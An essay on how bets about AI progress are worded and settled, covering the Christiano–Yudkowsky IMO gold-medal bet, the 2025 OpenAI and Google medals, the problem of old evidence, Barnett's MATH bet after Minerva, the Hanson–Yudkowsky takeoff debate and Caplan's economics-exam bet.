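Christiano settled the matter by telling Manifold traders that he would now judge by the 2025 Olympiad alone, because his criterion had been an AI built before the contest. He added that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. The ruling follows from Christiano's wording, under which o3-mini came too late for the 2024 problems. Yudkowsky's wording doesn't support it, because a new model that could win gold on problems it had never seen would show that the technical capability existed, whichever year the problems came from. The ruling made little difference, because traders soon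 reported that o3-mini did badly on olympiad problems.

The qualifying years had already changed once. Christiano's February 2022 prediction covered four contests, but an update that the market's creator attributed to Christiano listed only 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The number of contests matters because the problems vary so much. Christiano's main worry had been a specialised theorem-proving program without much general ability, which might be able to win gold in the 10–20% of years when the problems happened to suit it. Take 15% as the chance in any one year, and assume that the program doesn't improve and that the years are independent. The chance that at least one contest suits it is then 1 − 0.85^*n*, where *n* is the number of contests:

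- 15% for one contest
- 39% for three
- 48% for four
- 96% for twenty

A rule that let developers try any past Olympiad at any time would have made a gold medal far more likely without any advance in AI. Christiano said he would have given that version of the bet a "much much higher probability".

### What "built before the IMO" meant

The market fell from 82% in May to 45% by 12 July 2025. The exams were on 15 and 16 July, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). By then, Christiano had clarified on Manifold that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold.

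A system counted as "built" once its developers had written the software, its computers physically existed, and someone had chosen which software and parameters to use for the attempt. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. A company also could not prepare a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts, and report whichever won gold, because it would be choosing its entrant after the contest, with information nobody had beforehand. But one system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches, as long as it chose between them automatically, and a hundred companies could each make their own attempt.

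Outsiders could not check most of this, so Christiano relied on the date of the attempt. If it came less than a week after the Olympiad and nothing suggested that the company had adjusted its system after a failure, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt. The longer a company waited, the less he would trust it, because a company whose system was ready before the contest had no obvious reason to wait.

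In April, one trader explained why a later deadline was risky. Solutions to Olympiad problems appear online almost the next day, so by December any new model's training data would probably include them. A company might say it had filtered them out, but nobody could confirm that. He also doubted that a language model has a clear build date, since developers train it in stages over months. A company could release a model in October and wrongly say that its data ended in May.

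Others thought the extra months were useful because a company might build a gold-medal AI before July and keep it secret for a while, particularly if it thought the system was close to something more powerful. A bet can allow for this by setting separate deadlines for building and publishing, which is roughly what Christiano did.

Christiano admitted that the end-of-2025 version had some basis, because he had used that date himself early in the conversation. He would have given 10% instead of 8% to a version that let developers attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory based on such an attempt, Christiano would not love it but would not think it crazy, since the two would have been predicting different events.

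### The gold medals and the market's resolution

On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025) reported it on his blog the same day, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Google announced its own gold-medal result on Monday 21 July. Olympiad coordinators had graded Google's answers, while former medallists had graded OpenAI's. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems.

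Neither AI system solved problem 6, the hardest under the procedure Christiano had fixed in advance, so the event he had separately given a 4% chance did not happen. The gold medals were enough to settle his main prediction. Both were announced within a week of the exams, so it was plausible that the systems had been built before 15 July, and Christiano confirmed the result.

The play-money market resolved YES between 19 July and 14 November 2025, and a reader of Christiano's post had reported the outcome by the later date. Several versions of the market's page have "resolved Dec 9" at the top, but this is not the date of the YES. It refers to a version that Manifold had opened for cash prizes and then closed because the resolution criteria were too loose. The same words were already on the page in February 2025, next to "N/A", months before the medals, and the play-money market was still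 trading in May.

### The same medals under other date rules

Yudkowsky would have lost his bet with Christiano if they had used the Grand Challenge's rules as written, which required a model to be released before the contest. He had dismissed this requirement in 2021 as a foolish obstacle. In 2025, OpenAI had not released its model before the contest and did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for months. Google's model was not public either.

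Other people ran markets with stricter dates. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. The access condition was lenient, requiring only that some people outside the lab had been able to run the model, but no publicly accessible model came close to gold in an independent evaluation.

One trader objected that researchers had just published a paper in which a public model did much better on the 2025 problems. The market's creator rejected the objection because the researchers had given the model hints and drawn many answers from it. He argued that people who know the solutions can steer a model towards them, perhaps without meaning to. His extreme example was a prompt that contains the solution and asks the model to repeat it. He promised that if the exact same prompting method also earned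 gold or nearly so with those models in 2026, he would pay YES bettors twice what they would have won.

That would have been a good test, because the method would have been older than the problems. It also shows that a build date can refer to the model alone or to the model together with the prompts and software around it. Traders had the same argument about Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which required only that developers had released the model, or described it in detail, before the contest. One trader thought new software around an old model should disqualify it, though he admitted he had money on the outcome. Christiano's definition avoids most of this problem because it covers both the software and the parameters.

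A fourth market used the publication date. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. This deadline left time for grading while limiting the risk that a model had trained on the solutions. OpenAI and Google both announced their results well within the month.

### Vasco Grilo's offer on superintelligence

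The recognition date matters most in a bet offered by Vasco Grilo, who expects much slower AI progress than many people who worry about AI do. The bet is tied to a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI. If the question resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, Grilo pays $10,000 the following month. If it has not resolved by then, his opponent pays him $10,000 in January 2029. Both sums rise with inflation from January 2025.

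The Metaculus question asks how much time will pass between a weaker form of general AI and superintelligence. One reader objected that if people cannot agree on when the weaker form arrived, the question might resolve ambiguously even though superintelligence plainly exists. Grilo, who offered the bet, replied that the terms were neutral because no money would change hands in that case. But the terms seem to favor him. If superintelligence never arrives, the question will probably stay open and he will collect. An ambiguous resolution is more likely after superintelligence arrives, when it would cancel a bet his opponent should have won.

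Superintelligence could also exist before it is publicly recognized. A company could build it in October 2028 and test it privately for months, or Metaculus could take until spring to decide that it qualifies. In either case, Grilo's opponent would owe him $10,000 despite having been right about the technology.

A delay between when superintelligence first exists and when it is recognized can make a fair bet unfair. Suppose someone puts a 50% chance on superintelligence existing by the end of 2028, with 8 percentage points of that in the last six months, and bets $10,000 on it at even odds. If the bet requires recognition by the deadline and recognition always takes six months, their chance of winning falls to 42%. Their expected loss is then 0.58 × $10,000 − 0.42 × $10,000, or $1,600.

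Grilo was willing to agree on a later date if it made the bet worthwhile for his opponent. Moving the deadline to the middle of 2029 would solve the problem in this example, but nobody knows how long recognition will take. If it were quick, the opponent could win with a system built in 2029. They could instead require the system to be built by the end of 2028 and give Metaculus until the end of 2029 to recognise it, although this would delay payment by a year.

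## Evidence that existed before the bet

Suppose an AI system passes a professional translators' exam in 2026, and Ana and Ben both read about it. In January 2027 they make their bet on AI-translated novels. By late 2030 the publisher still hasn't printed one, and Ana argues that the exam should count in her favor because it shows she was right about the technology.

The exam shouldn't help her, because both of them knew about it when they agreed on the odds. It was part of the reason she was willing to risk $300 against Ben's $100, so letting it also influence the outcome would count it twice.

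### What double counting does to the odds

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that before the exam Ana thinks fast and slow progress in AI translation are equally likely. She also thinks an AI has an 80% chance of passing by 2026 if progress is fast, and a 40% chance if it is slow. After it passes, her probability of fast progress should be

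0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%.

She gives the publisher's novel a 90% chance if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. The exam therefore raises her overall chance of winning from 60% to 70%. She needs 75% to break even, so she should turn the bet down.

But suppose she forgets that her 67% already accounts for the exam and applies the theorem to the exam again. Her probability of fast progress rises to 80% and her chance of winning to 78%, so she takes the bet. She expects to gain $12 on average, when by her own assumptions she should expect to lose $20.

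A bystander in 2030 can make the same mistake by starting from the odds and then adjusting them for the exam. The odds already reflect whatever weight the parties gave the exam before they bet, so the adjustment counts it again. This is true even though the odds are only a rough record of what the parties believed, and nobody can work out from them how much weight either gave the exam.

### The problem of old evidence

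Taken literally, Bayes' theorem seems to make known facts useless as evidence for anything. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). For a theory T and a piece of evidence E, the theorem is

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) ÷ P(E).

If people are already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E given T) are both 1. The right-hand side of Bayes' theorem then reduces to P(T), so E does not change the probability of the theory.

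Glymour's best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for his theory, even though the formula gives no weight to evidence that was already known.

Ana had already used the exam to form her opinion, but nobody had counted Mercury's orbit in favour of general relativity before 1915, since the theory didn't exist. So a fact's age doesn't disqualify it. It matters whether someone has already taken the fact into account for the claim in question.

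Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), argued that physicists learned something new in 1915 when they discovered that general relativity implies the shift in Mercury's orbit. The usual Bayesian model assumes that people see every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber dropped that assumption, so that discovering a consequence can change a probability, as an observation can. His account fits bettors well, because they often know a fact for months before they see what follows from it. It works less well for a student who learns about the theory and the orbit in the same lesson, because the orbit still seems to support the theory even though she makes no later discovery.

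Colin Howson defended a different answer in *The "Old Evidence" Problem* (1991). He measured a fact's support for a theory by how much the fact would raise the theory's probability for someone who knew everything else but not that fact. Ana got from 50% to 67% this way, and she could repeat the calculation in 2030 to explain why the exam was good evidence. But she couldn't use it to raise her probability again, because her probability already took the exam into account.

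Howson's method is hard to apply because people can't easily set aside one piece of knowledge on its own. To imagine what they would have thought about AI in April 2022 if they had never heard of GPT-3, they also have to forget the articles, products and investments that followed from it, so two honest people could come up with very different numbers.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers also disagree about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means fitting a fact that people already knew when they devised the theory. John Maynard Keynes thought the order made no difference in itself, because the logical relation between the theory and the fact is the same either way.

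Patrick Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), used coin tosses to argue that a successful prediction counts for more than a fit to known results. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and then guesses the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both lists match the same 99 tosses, but almost everyone would trust the second person's guess about the last one. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is 1 in 2^99, so that person probably has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

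In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) gave a reason that applies to more ordinary theories. Anyone who can adjust a theory freely can make it fit past data, including the accidents in the data, but such a theory tends to fail on new cases. Successful prediction of new data is therefore a sign that the theory wasn't overfitted. Hitchcock and Sober don't think prediction is always better evidence than a fit to known data, because the fitted theory may have been simple, with little room for adjustment.

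Keynes seems right about the relation between a theory and a fact, while Maher's point is about how far to trust the person who produced the theory. A bet mostly helps with judging that person, because it fixes a forecast in advance and its author can't later adjust it to match what happened.

### Facts that one or both parties missed

The rule against counting shared evidence twice is easy to apply to Ana's exam, but harder when a bettor hasn't noticed a published result. Barnett, for example, missed the AlphaCode paper's warning about faulty tests in the APPS benchmark. He also thought random guessing would score 20% on MMLU, when the true figure is 25%.

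His odds didn't reflect these facts, so learning them should have changed his mind, but it shouldn't have changed the terms of the bet. His opponents had no special access to the AlphaCode paper, and if ignorance of published work were an excuse, bettors would have a reason not to read it. The MMLU mistake was also smaller than it sounds, since correcting it lowers the share of answers a model must know to score 80% only from 75% to about 73%.

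One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked for the best existing score on each test, the history of those scores and the human results. Attaching such a list to the terms would show what both sides knew on the first day and whether anyone had already met a milestone.

A fact that only one party knows causes a different problem, since the other party's odds can't reflect it. Suppose Ben thinks a milestone has a 40% chance and offers an even-odds bet of $100 against it. He expects to gain $20. But if one in five of the people who would accept has seen an unreleased system that already meets the milestone, Ben's opponent wins with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%, and Ben should expect to lose $4.

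If the only purpose of the bet is to make money, it's reasonable to say that this is Ben's own fault, because people win bets by knowing more than the other side. If the two of them want to find out who forecasts better, they could each declare any unpublished results they have seen and exclude those systems. In either case, Ben should treat a quick acceptance as some evidence that he's wrong.

A model may have a latent capability, an ability that nobody has yet drawn out or measured. If someone first draws it out after the bet, the evidence is new even though the ability existed before. Neither party could have included that evidence in the odds, so counting it now doesn't count it twice. The bet's wording may still exclude it, for example by counting only systems that developers finish after the bet.

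A claim that an ability was latent is more convincing if it was made before the surprising result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) has some of this earlier support. In March 2025, its writer had said that public models such as o3-mini had much of the raw material for solving problems from that year's US olympiad, although every model had done badly on them at first. He thought minor improvements would be enough. When Google's Deep Think later did well on the US and international olympiads, he could say that it had realised a potential he had already described.

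### Minerva and the MATH benchmark

Latent ability came up in the argument over Barnett's bet only after the result. In June 2022, less than three months after he and Besiroglu offered the bet, Google presented a language model called Minerva. It scored 50.3% on MATH, the set of competition-style problems in one of their seven milestones. The best published score until then was 6.9%.

The milestone required 90%, so Minerva didn't meet it. But Barnett put his chances of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. Those are the break-even probabilities for the two bets, so by his estimates Minerva had eliminated his expected profit.

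He was less impressed by what it meant for AI in general. He had just downloaded the MATH problems and found many of them simple. He had also learned that the 6.9% came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned for the task. Researchers hadn't fine-tuned anything larger, so the low record no longer surprised him. He said his median date for AGI had moved only a few years closer.

One of Barnett's opponents in the bet saw Minerva mainly as evidence of what existing models could already do. He thought Barnett was saying the same, but Barnett replied that he wasn't. The opponent explained that if a fine-tuned GPT-2 had set the record, much of the ability would have been latent in models that existed when they made the bet. He thought the new prompting and data cleaning had also revealed latent ability. Even so, he believed someone in Barnett's position should shorten his timelines significantly.

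#### How much of the ability was latent

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, which the researchers built by further training PaLM, a general language model from Google, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary cleaning often strips formulas out of web pages, so they used a process that kept them. They had Minerva answer each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. This works because correct attempts all reach the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

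The paper's results allow a rough test of the opponent's claim that much of the ability was latent:

| Model | How researchers used it | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fine-tuned for the task | 6.9% |
| PaLM, largest version | No extra technical training | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | No extra training by Google | 19.1% |
| Minerva, largest version | One answer per problem | 33.6% |
| Minerva, largest version | Most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

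Google had announced PaLM in early April 2022, days before the bet, and davinci-002 was probably public by then. The 19.1% score supports the opponent, because it shows that an available model could score nearly three times the published record. PaLM's score complicates both men's arguments. PaLM was hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 but did only slightly better, so the choice of a small model can't by itself explain why the record was so low.

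Voting also supports the opponent, because it needs no new training and researchers could have tried it on older models. It multiplied the largest Minerva's score by about 1.5, and the same gain would have raised davinci-002's score to roughly 29%. By this estimate, models that existed when they made the bet could have achieved about half of the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%. The estimate is crude, because voting multiplied the smallest Minerva's score by 1.8 and might have helped davinci-002 more or less than it helped either Minerva model.

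The other half is harder to call latent. According to Lewkowycz and colleagues, the mathematical web pages and scientific papers were not in PaLM's original training data. The largest Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the new mixture, and its single-answer score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. Some of that training may have helped PaLM use what it had already learned, but much of it probably taught the model new mathematics.

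The word "latent" is more useful if it covers only what people can get from a model without teaching it anything new. The opponent could say that Minerva was latent in April because the papers, the web pages and PaLM all existed then, so anyone with Google's computers could have made it. By that standard, almost any advance that comes a few months after a bet is latent, and a forecaster could explain away nearly every early surprise.

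Even that narrower definition is imprecise, because a score depends on how researchers run the test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks are highly sensitive to prompt wording, random seeds and even hardware. They studied more recent models, but their finding is a reason not to treat PaLM's 8.8% as a precise measure of what PaLM could do.

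#### Whether Barnett should have shortened his timelines

His opponent had a good point that if AI is already further along than one thought, it will reach the target sooner than expected, even if progress is no faster. This holds however much of the ability was latent. If Barnett had expected scores to rise from 7% by 10 percentage points a year, they would have reached 90% after 8.3 years. If existing models could really have scored 30%, the same rate would take only six years.

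Barnett replied that MATH had turned out to contain mostly simple problems, and that he didn't see why he should update much if he already thought language models could do those. He thought he had mainly learned that the test was easier than its reputation suggested, which made a high score weaker evidence about AGI. He gave Minerva some credit for a few harder problems, but noted that Google had selected those examples.

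This defence is only partly convincing. Barnett later estimated that about 80% of MATH was routine. On that estimate, PaLM solved at most 11% of the routine problems and davinci-002 at most 24%, while Minerva could have solved as many as 63%. Barnett therefore had little reason to think, from the earlier models' scores, that they could reliably do simple mathematics, and unless he thought so anyway, Minerva should have surprised him.

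His argument about the test was stronger. Anyone who had taken a score of 90% on MATH as a sign that AGI was near should have revised that view after reading the problems. This revision partly offsets the effect of AI reaching 90% sooner. It would offset it completely only if routine mathematics had no bearing on AGI, and Barnett had put routine mathematics on a list of things AI should master first.

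Barnett had already shortened his median timeline by a few years, so the two men disagreed mainly about the size of the change. After conceding the bet in 2023, Barnett wrote in a comment that his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047 over two years. Minerva was only one of many reasons for that shift, but his opponent had at least judged its direction well.

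The opponent also proposed a second bet at the same odds, with something else in place of MATH. This would have been a sensible way to continue the argument, because both would have known about Minerva when they agreed to it. Barnett declined. He knew of no other good dataset, and said his mistake had been drafting the original list carelessly.

### AlphaGo Zero and the debate about sudden takeoff

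Unlike Barnett and his opponents, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had no agreement on what would decide their debate about sudden AI takeoff, which began on a blog in 2008 and included a live event in 2011. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could improve itself until it far surpassed everyone else within weeks or hours, which he called "foom". Hanson expected growth to spread across many AI systems, companies and owners, with no single project leaving the rest of the world behind.

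In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky claimed it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program became superhuman after three days, while people had spent centuries developing their knowledge of Go. He understood Hanson to believe that AI would need large amounts of accumulated human knowledge and many specialised components from different companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, came from one laboratory and got stronger when its developers stopped using human knowledge.

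He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He explained that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than he was.

That can be a legitimate argument. Suppose Yudkowsky would have given such fast progress a 10% chance and Hanson 2%. Yudkowsky would have given the actual outcome five times the probability Hanson did, even though he would have lost an even-odds bet against it. But neither had written down a probability, and Hanson didn't accept that his view made AlphaGo Zero unlikely.

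Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list, and he had never claimed that no more would be found. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and thought most real problems would still need complicated combinations of many tools. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero was very weak evidence either way.

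Some of Hanson's readers thought he was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence at all. One pointed out that Go programs used to need a lot of specific knowledge about the game, which a better general method had replaced. This criticism seems fair, because a theory about the need for complexity should lose at least a little credibility when a simpler system does better. But Hanson's point about breadth is still strong. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, and Go has fixed rules that let a program generate unlimited practice.

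Another reader asked what evidence would convince Hanson's supporters that foom was likely. One of them, who described himself as uncertain, said he would look for a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. His answer came nine years after the original debate began, and it was closer to resolution criteria than anything Yudkowsky had cited from that debate.

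### Scoring the debate fifteen years later

In 2023 the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through some 700 pages of the debate and related writings for predictions that later events could test. Its author decided each one by asking which man's view would have left a believer more surprised. Five seemed fairly clear:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
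| Is Cyc, a huge handmade database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

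The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but said a different weighting could make the two equal or put Hanson far ahead.

AlphaGo Zero was among the harder questions to decide. The author accepted it as some evidence that AI can do without human knowledge. But DeepMind's later StarCraft II program began by learning from human games, and GPT-4 learned from vast amounts of human writing. If systems like GPT-4 are a better guide to general AI, this evidence favours Hanson. One reader defended AlphaGo Zero's relevance, arguing that it had improved explosively at Go without redesigning itself, so a sudden takeoff might not require self-improvement.

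Readers also disputed the supposedly clear results. Some thought that language models were bad at sharing what they had learned and that developers usually trained new ones from scratch. Others replied that people can average two networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or train one model on another's output. The first group answered that averaging works only if the networks started out the same way. Both sides have a point, because Hanson and Yudkowsky never specified what counted as "easily".

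The result on computing power got the most attention. One reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, than from a shipment of modern chips. The retrospective's author answered that between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms made training about 44 times more efficient, while the computing power used for the largest runs grew more than 10,000-fold. That answer is persuasive against the claim that algorithms were much more important, but it doesn't show that computing power would have achieved much without them.

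Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same trend. In a discussion with him, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that getting results with thousands of chips looked like an early success. Yudkowsky called it an early failure of Hanson's arguments that AI wouldn't scale quickly, though he conceded that this was harder to call in 2008 than in 2018. So the growth of computing power supports Hanson on what drove progress and Yudkowsky on how fast it came.

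Yudkowsky has also said that during the debate he argued for something like the success of GPT-3, reasoning that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The retrospective's author searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. He did find Yudkowsky saying that human-level AI would be able to do many different things, but that is a claim about the range of its abilities, and a very complicated machine could have that range.

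Hanson had warned of this kind of difficulty in the debate. He thought people can't reliably tell a theory that explains the past from one they have unconsciously fitted to it, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. The retrospective argues that events supported him. Yudkowsky's forecasts about computing power drew on human evolution and chimpanzee brain size and mostly failed, while Hanson's forecasts about shared designs drew on ordinary economics and mostly succeeded. That is a small sample, chosen and judged by one person who already knew the outcomes.

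## When a reported result is accepted

Suppose the publisher in Ana and Ben's bet releases a novel in 2030 and announces that an AI translated it with no human editing. Ana asks for her $100. Ben wants to know whether the model had trained on an older human translation of the same book, whether someone at the AI company picked the best of fifty drafts, and how the publisher knows that nobody edited the text. Unless the terms cover these questions, Ana and Ben will argue about them when both already know which answers win the money.

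### Conditions on a claimed success

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao explained how much the conditions of a test can affect its results. He imagined a team leader at the International Mathematical Olympiad who gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, or lets them use textbooks and the internet. The leader might also have all six students work together, steer them away from dead ends, and submit only their best answer. If no answer was good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without telling anyone. Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered conditions.

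One reply was that an AI's gold medal is impressive under any of these conditions, because nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of this help. That is reasonable for a general impression of AI, but bettors have to decide which kinds of help to allow, because a little help can carry a system over a bet's threshold.

A rule against contamination stops a model from winning by recalling the answers. It is easy to apply to exact copies of the test questions, but not to similar ones. In a discussion of another bet on an AI gold medal, one commenter limited the question to an AI that had never trained on earlier contest problems. Another called that condition ridiculous, because human contestants practise on old problems too. A third guessed that anyone who had read every published olympiad problem would find a couple of the new ones familiar enough to solve without much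 creativity. A ban on training with earlier problems would exclude almost all modern language models, however capable, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text. Bettors can avoid most of this argument by using only questions written after the developers finished the model.

Limits on tools keep the test focused on the model's own reasoning. Barnett and Besiroglu reasonably banned calculators and code from their MATH milestone, since a short program can sometimes find an answer by trying every possibility. But people who use AI at work routinely let it run code, so a ban could exclude a system that does the job well in practice.

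Limits on human help prevent people from doing the hard part themselves and crediting the machine. But a literal ban on human help would disqualify the operator who relayed moves between the computer and John Tromp's Go board. A better rule would ban help from anyone who has seen the problems and could pass on a hint.

A cost limit rules out successes that depend on enormous resources, as Tromp and Darren Cook's $5,000 limit on hardware was meant to do. A time limit isn't enough, because a company can run thousands of chips at once. Tao compared this to putting the students in a machine where months pass for them during a four-and-a-half-hour exam. But the first system to do something new is often expensive, so a cap could delay its recognition until prices fall. If Ana claims that AI will replace translators, she should accept a cap, since few publishers will pay more for a machine than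 for a person. The cost is irrelevant if she claims only that AI can translate a novel well.

Limiting attempts reduces the role of luck. It also penalises a system that fails at first, notices the mistake and corrects it, which is how people write most software. Independent grading prevents a company from scoring its own work too generously. However, it can exclude a real success if the company won't show the work to outsiders or nobody qualified has time to grade it.

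### The two Olympiad gold medals of 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same score at the 2025 Olympiad, but they produced and checked their results differently.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | An experimental general-purpose reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions at once |
| Conditions | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet | Official problem statements, within the 4.5-hour limit |
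| Preparation | General training that included curated mathematical data | Extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, and hints on approaching Olympiad problems |
| Graders | Three former medallists, who had to agree on every score | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| Announcement | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |

The graders mattered because both systems had only just reached gold. Each got full marks on five problems, and losing a single point would have meant silver. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI's were much rougher. Ernest Davis, once a top competitor in the US olympiad, compared their style to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

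OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone with enough mathematical knowledge could check them for mistakes. This makes its choice of graders less worrying. But outsiders couldn't check the time limit or the absence of tools, and had to trust the company about both. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

Google's result was officially graded, but a strict opponent might object to how the model was prepared. Contestants study old solutions and learn general strategies, but they can't take notes into the exam. Google said it had given Gemini "access to" its collection of solutions, which leaves open whether the model could consult them while it worked. Gemini's instructions also included hints. OpenAI said its model hadn't looked anything up.

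Two sensible-sounding rules would therefore have given opposite results. A bet that required official grading would have accepted Google's medal and rejected OpenAI's. A bet that banned notes and hints during the exam would have accepted OpenAI's, if the company's account is true, and probably rejected Google's. Christiano's terms included neither rule, so either medal would have satisfied them.

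Official grading also depends on what the organisers offer. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the organisers had emailed the company roughly two months earlier about a version of the contest in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language option. Someone involved with the contest thought OpenAI could have joined the official assessment if it had asked. Both accounts may be true, and either way a capable system went without an official grade for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability.

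The organisers also influenced when companies announced their results. By one account, the companies that cooperated with them had agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Google then got permission to publish a week earlier. OpenAI had spoken to one board member, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony. If a bet had required an officially certified result by 25 July, Google's medal would have counted only because the organisers let it publish early.

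### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023, nine months after offering to bet against rapid progress, Barnett took the optimistic side of a bet with Bryan Caplan. Caplan had given ChatGPT the midterm from his labour economics course at the end of 2022, and it had scored 31 out of 100, a D. He thought new technologies fail to live up to the hype at least 95% of the time. According to Barnett, he had also won all 24 of his previous bets. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, published these terms:

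- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI may take each exam only once, and Caplan will grade it as he would a student.
- Barnett wins if it gets an A or A- on at least five of the six.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept. The judge can replace an exam with the next most recent one.
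- If the judge excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.
- Each man stakes $500, and Barnett pays his in advance. If death or incapacity prevents either from complying, Caplan's heirs keep that money.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. It scored 73 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). Only three students had scored higher, and an A began at 60. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029.

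In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) says he first suspected contamination. He had posted the questions on his blog in January with his own suggested answers, and GPT-4 might have been trained on them. Friends who knew the field assured him that it hadn't. He then gave it a midterm from a course he had never taught, so no earlier exams existed. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class, and Caplan called this "the real deal".

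New questions were a much better test for contamination than assurances about training data. Contamination would mean that GPT-4 had been trained on the exam itself. Some of the questions covered Caplan's own published arguments, which may well have been in the training data, but that was comparable to exam preparation, since his students had the readings too.

The formal test has weaker protection than this second exam did. Caplan's six most recent midterms could span several years, and he might have put some online. Each successful appeal brings in an older exam, which is more likely to be in the training data. One reader asked whether Barnett could train an AI on Caplan's lectures and old midterms, and the terms don't seem to prohibit this.

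#### Attempts and graders

Barnett had also run GPT-4 on the original midterm and graded it himself, giving it 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He allowed one attempt per question and no hints, and warned that he had never taught economics. The two separate runs of the same model on the same exam give some idea of how much luck and grading matter.

One question asked whether evidence of severe problems in credit markets should make a selfish student more eager to stay in education. GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's run and earned all ten points, but answered "false" in Caplan's and earned four. Someone who could run the exam several times and keep the best answers would have had a considerable advantage.

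The rule of one attempt per exam matters more when the AI has to pass several. Suppose it has an 80% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent. The chance of at least five As out of six is

0.8^6 + 6 × 0.8^5 × 0.2 = 66%.

If Barnett could give the model each exam twice and keep the better grade, and all attempts were independent, the model's chance of an A on each exam would rise to 96% and his chance of winning the bet to 98%. In practice, a model tends to repeat some of its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

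The graders differed more than the totals suggest. On a question about inflation and the minimum wage, both runs produced the argument that low-paid workers would become poorer while employers might hire more of them. Barnett gave the answer he graded 8 points out of 20, and Caplan gave his 17. The answers were similar enough to suggest that much of the gap came from the graders. Barnett had bet on a high score, but he graded more harshly than Caplan both here and overall because he was trying to imitate Caplan's strictness.

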